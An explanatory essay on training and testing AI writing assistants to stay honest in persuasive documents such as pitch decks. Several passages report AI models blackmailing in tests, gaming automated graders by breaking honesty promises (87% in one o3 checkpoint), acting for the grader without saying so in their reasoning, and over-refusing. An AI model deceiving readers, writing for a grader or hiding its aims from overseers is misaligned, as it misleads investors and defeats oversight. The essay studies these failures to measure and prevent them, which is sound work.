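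The advice conversations closely resemble the founder's request. She has a reasonable goal, to raise money, and could reach it more easily by hiding the letter. A training example without reasoning would contain only her folder and an accurate slide. A reasoned example would add the assistant's note: "I've charted continuing customers only. An investor will use this line to judge next year, and she can't see the letter." The same reason applies to a laboratory that failed to repeat its pilot study, so a model that learned the reason might handle a grant application without having trained on one.

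The reasons have to stay in the note, because a model that learned to explain itself inside the slide would produce over-hedged decks. If nobody will read a note, a developer could teach the model the reasons through separate documents before training it on drafts. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

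Such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had first trained on documents about different specifications. One model might likewise learn from the paired slides that readers need material facts, while another might learn that large numbers are dangerous.

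These results may not carry over to persuasive writing. A model that won't blackmail an engineer may still draw a flattering chart, because that is a much smaller wrong and its user wants it. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect them to stop a model from exploiting its rewards when training encourages it to. If the developer keeps rewarding drafts for sales, giving the model good reasons not to mislead readers may not be enough to stop it.

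The gains lasted when Kutasov and colleagues continued training on tasks about avoiding harm, but a copywriting model would get different training. In a separate project on automating alignment research, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, cautioned more generally in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

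These findings support using reasons and cases together, which Kutasov and colleagues considered the most effective approach. They also mean that a developer learns little from testing the model on pitch decks like the ones it trained on.

### Drafts written for the grader

A model that produces honest drafts in training may have learned that readers need the truth, or only that a grader checks numbers against the folder. The two lessons lead to different drafts only when the model finds a way to mislead that the grader misses, such as a chart whose axis starts at $700,000.

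Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They then trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

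A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In another experiment, the original version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, while versions trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

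These were coding tasks, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a released assistant would mislead an investor. But the mechanism could apply to any model that a developer trains against an automatic grader. It would also undermine the reward calculation, which assumed that the grader catches a fixed share of fabrications. Training rewards the fabrications that the grader misses, so a grader that catches 40% at first may catch 10% later. The penalty would then have to rise from 0.30 to 1.20, and the fixed bar would stop working.

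More examples may not solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments earns the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so training doesn't favor the second. Reading the model's reasoning helps only sometimes. In their tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which would leave even less reasoning to check.

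A developer could adapt the experiment to persuasive writing, though this is only a proposal. One copy of the drafter would read documents reporting that graders reward decks that raise money while the company wants accurate ones, and the other would read that graders reward accuracy while the company wants decks that raise money. Both would then receive the founder's folder. If only the second copy's decks mentioned the customer's notice, the model would be writing for the grader. A simpler precaution is to keep one grader and some human reviewers out of training and use them only to check the results.

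### Testing against published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models, so outsiders can test whether the models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automates this test with models in three roles. A test maker reads one rule and writes prompts that might lead a model to break it. A candidate answers the prompts. A judge reads the rule, the prompt and the answer, and decides whether the candidate complied. The researchers tested 16 models with 20 prompts for each rule, or 2,360 prompts in all.

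The researchers focused on how often a company's model follows the company's rules, as judged by a model from the same company. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The method is still useful, but the ranking is weak evidence about current models because the companies' rules differed and the models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

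One of the rules, OpenAI's request that its models be "rationally optimistic", is relevant to forecasts. To test it, the test maker invented a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. The student's case is much like that of a founder who wants to hear that she will reach $19.2 million, except that an investor will also read the answer the founder gets.

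Ahmed and colleagues deliberately set a low bar by using one company's model as both candidate and judge. A model that doesn't realise the letter matters could write the misleading slide and then approve it. Judges can also follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. One OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaimers. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions might have saved a life. With a pitch deck, a judge could make the opposite mistake and approve a slide that left out the letter, because it applied OpenAI's narrow 2025 definition of a lie by omission.

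### Counting the failures separately

A test of persuasive writing should report deceptive drafts, refusals and over-hedged drafts as separate numbers. Suppose three models each receive 1,000 requests that an honest assistant could fulfil, at least in part:

| Failures per 1,000 requests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive drafts | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusals | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Over-hedged drafts | 10 | 10 | 65 |
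| Total | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A single score would rank these invented models equally, even though Model A mostly harms readers, Model B turns away honest users, and Model C produces copy that its users will probably rewrite with another tool. A developer who saw only the first row might choose B or C without noticing their drawbacks, and could reduce that row to zero with a model that refused everything.

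Testers should count fabrications and half-truths separately when they count deceptive drafts, since a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. They should count a refusal as a failure only if the assistant could have helped with an honest version. For example, an assistant should decline to write a fake testimonial but still write the rest of the page. Testers should also report how persuasive the honest drafts are, because an accurate page can still be too dull to serve the user's purpose.

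The requests should include kinds of document that the model hasn't trained on. If it learned from decks and product pages, the test could use grant applications and fundraising letters. The test should also include users who push back. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini abandoned many of its correct answers under pressure, and a founder may well ask for the 8% chart three times. If a model refuses at first and then gives in, the test should count the result as a deceptive draft.

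Detecting rare failures requires a large test. If a model produces no deceptive drafts in 300 independent requests, its true rate of deceptive drafts could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% standard. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 requests with no failures, and a grader that catches every deceptive draft.
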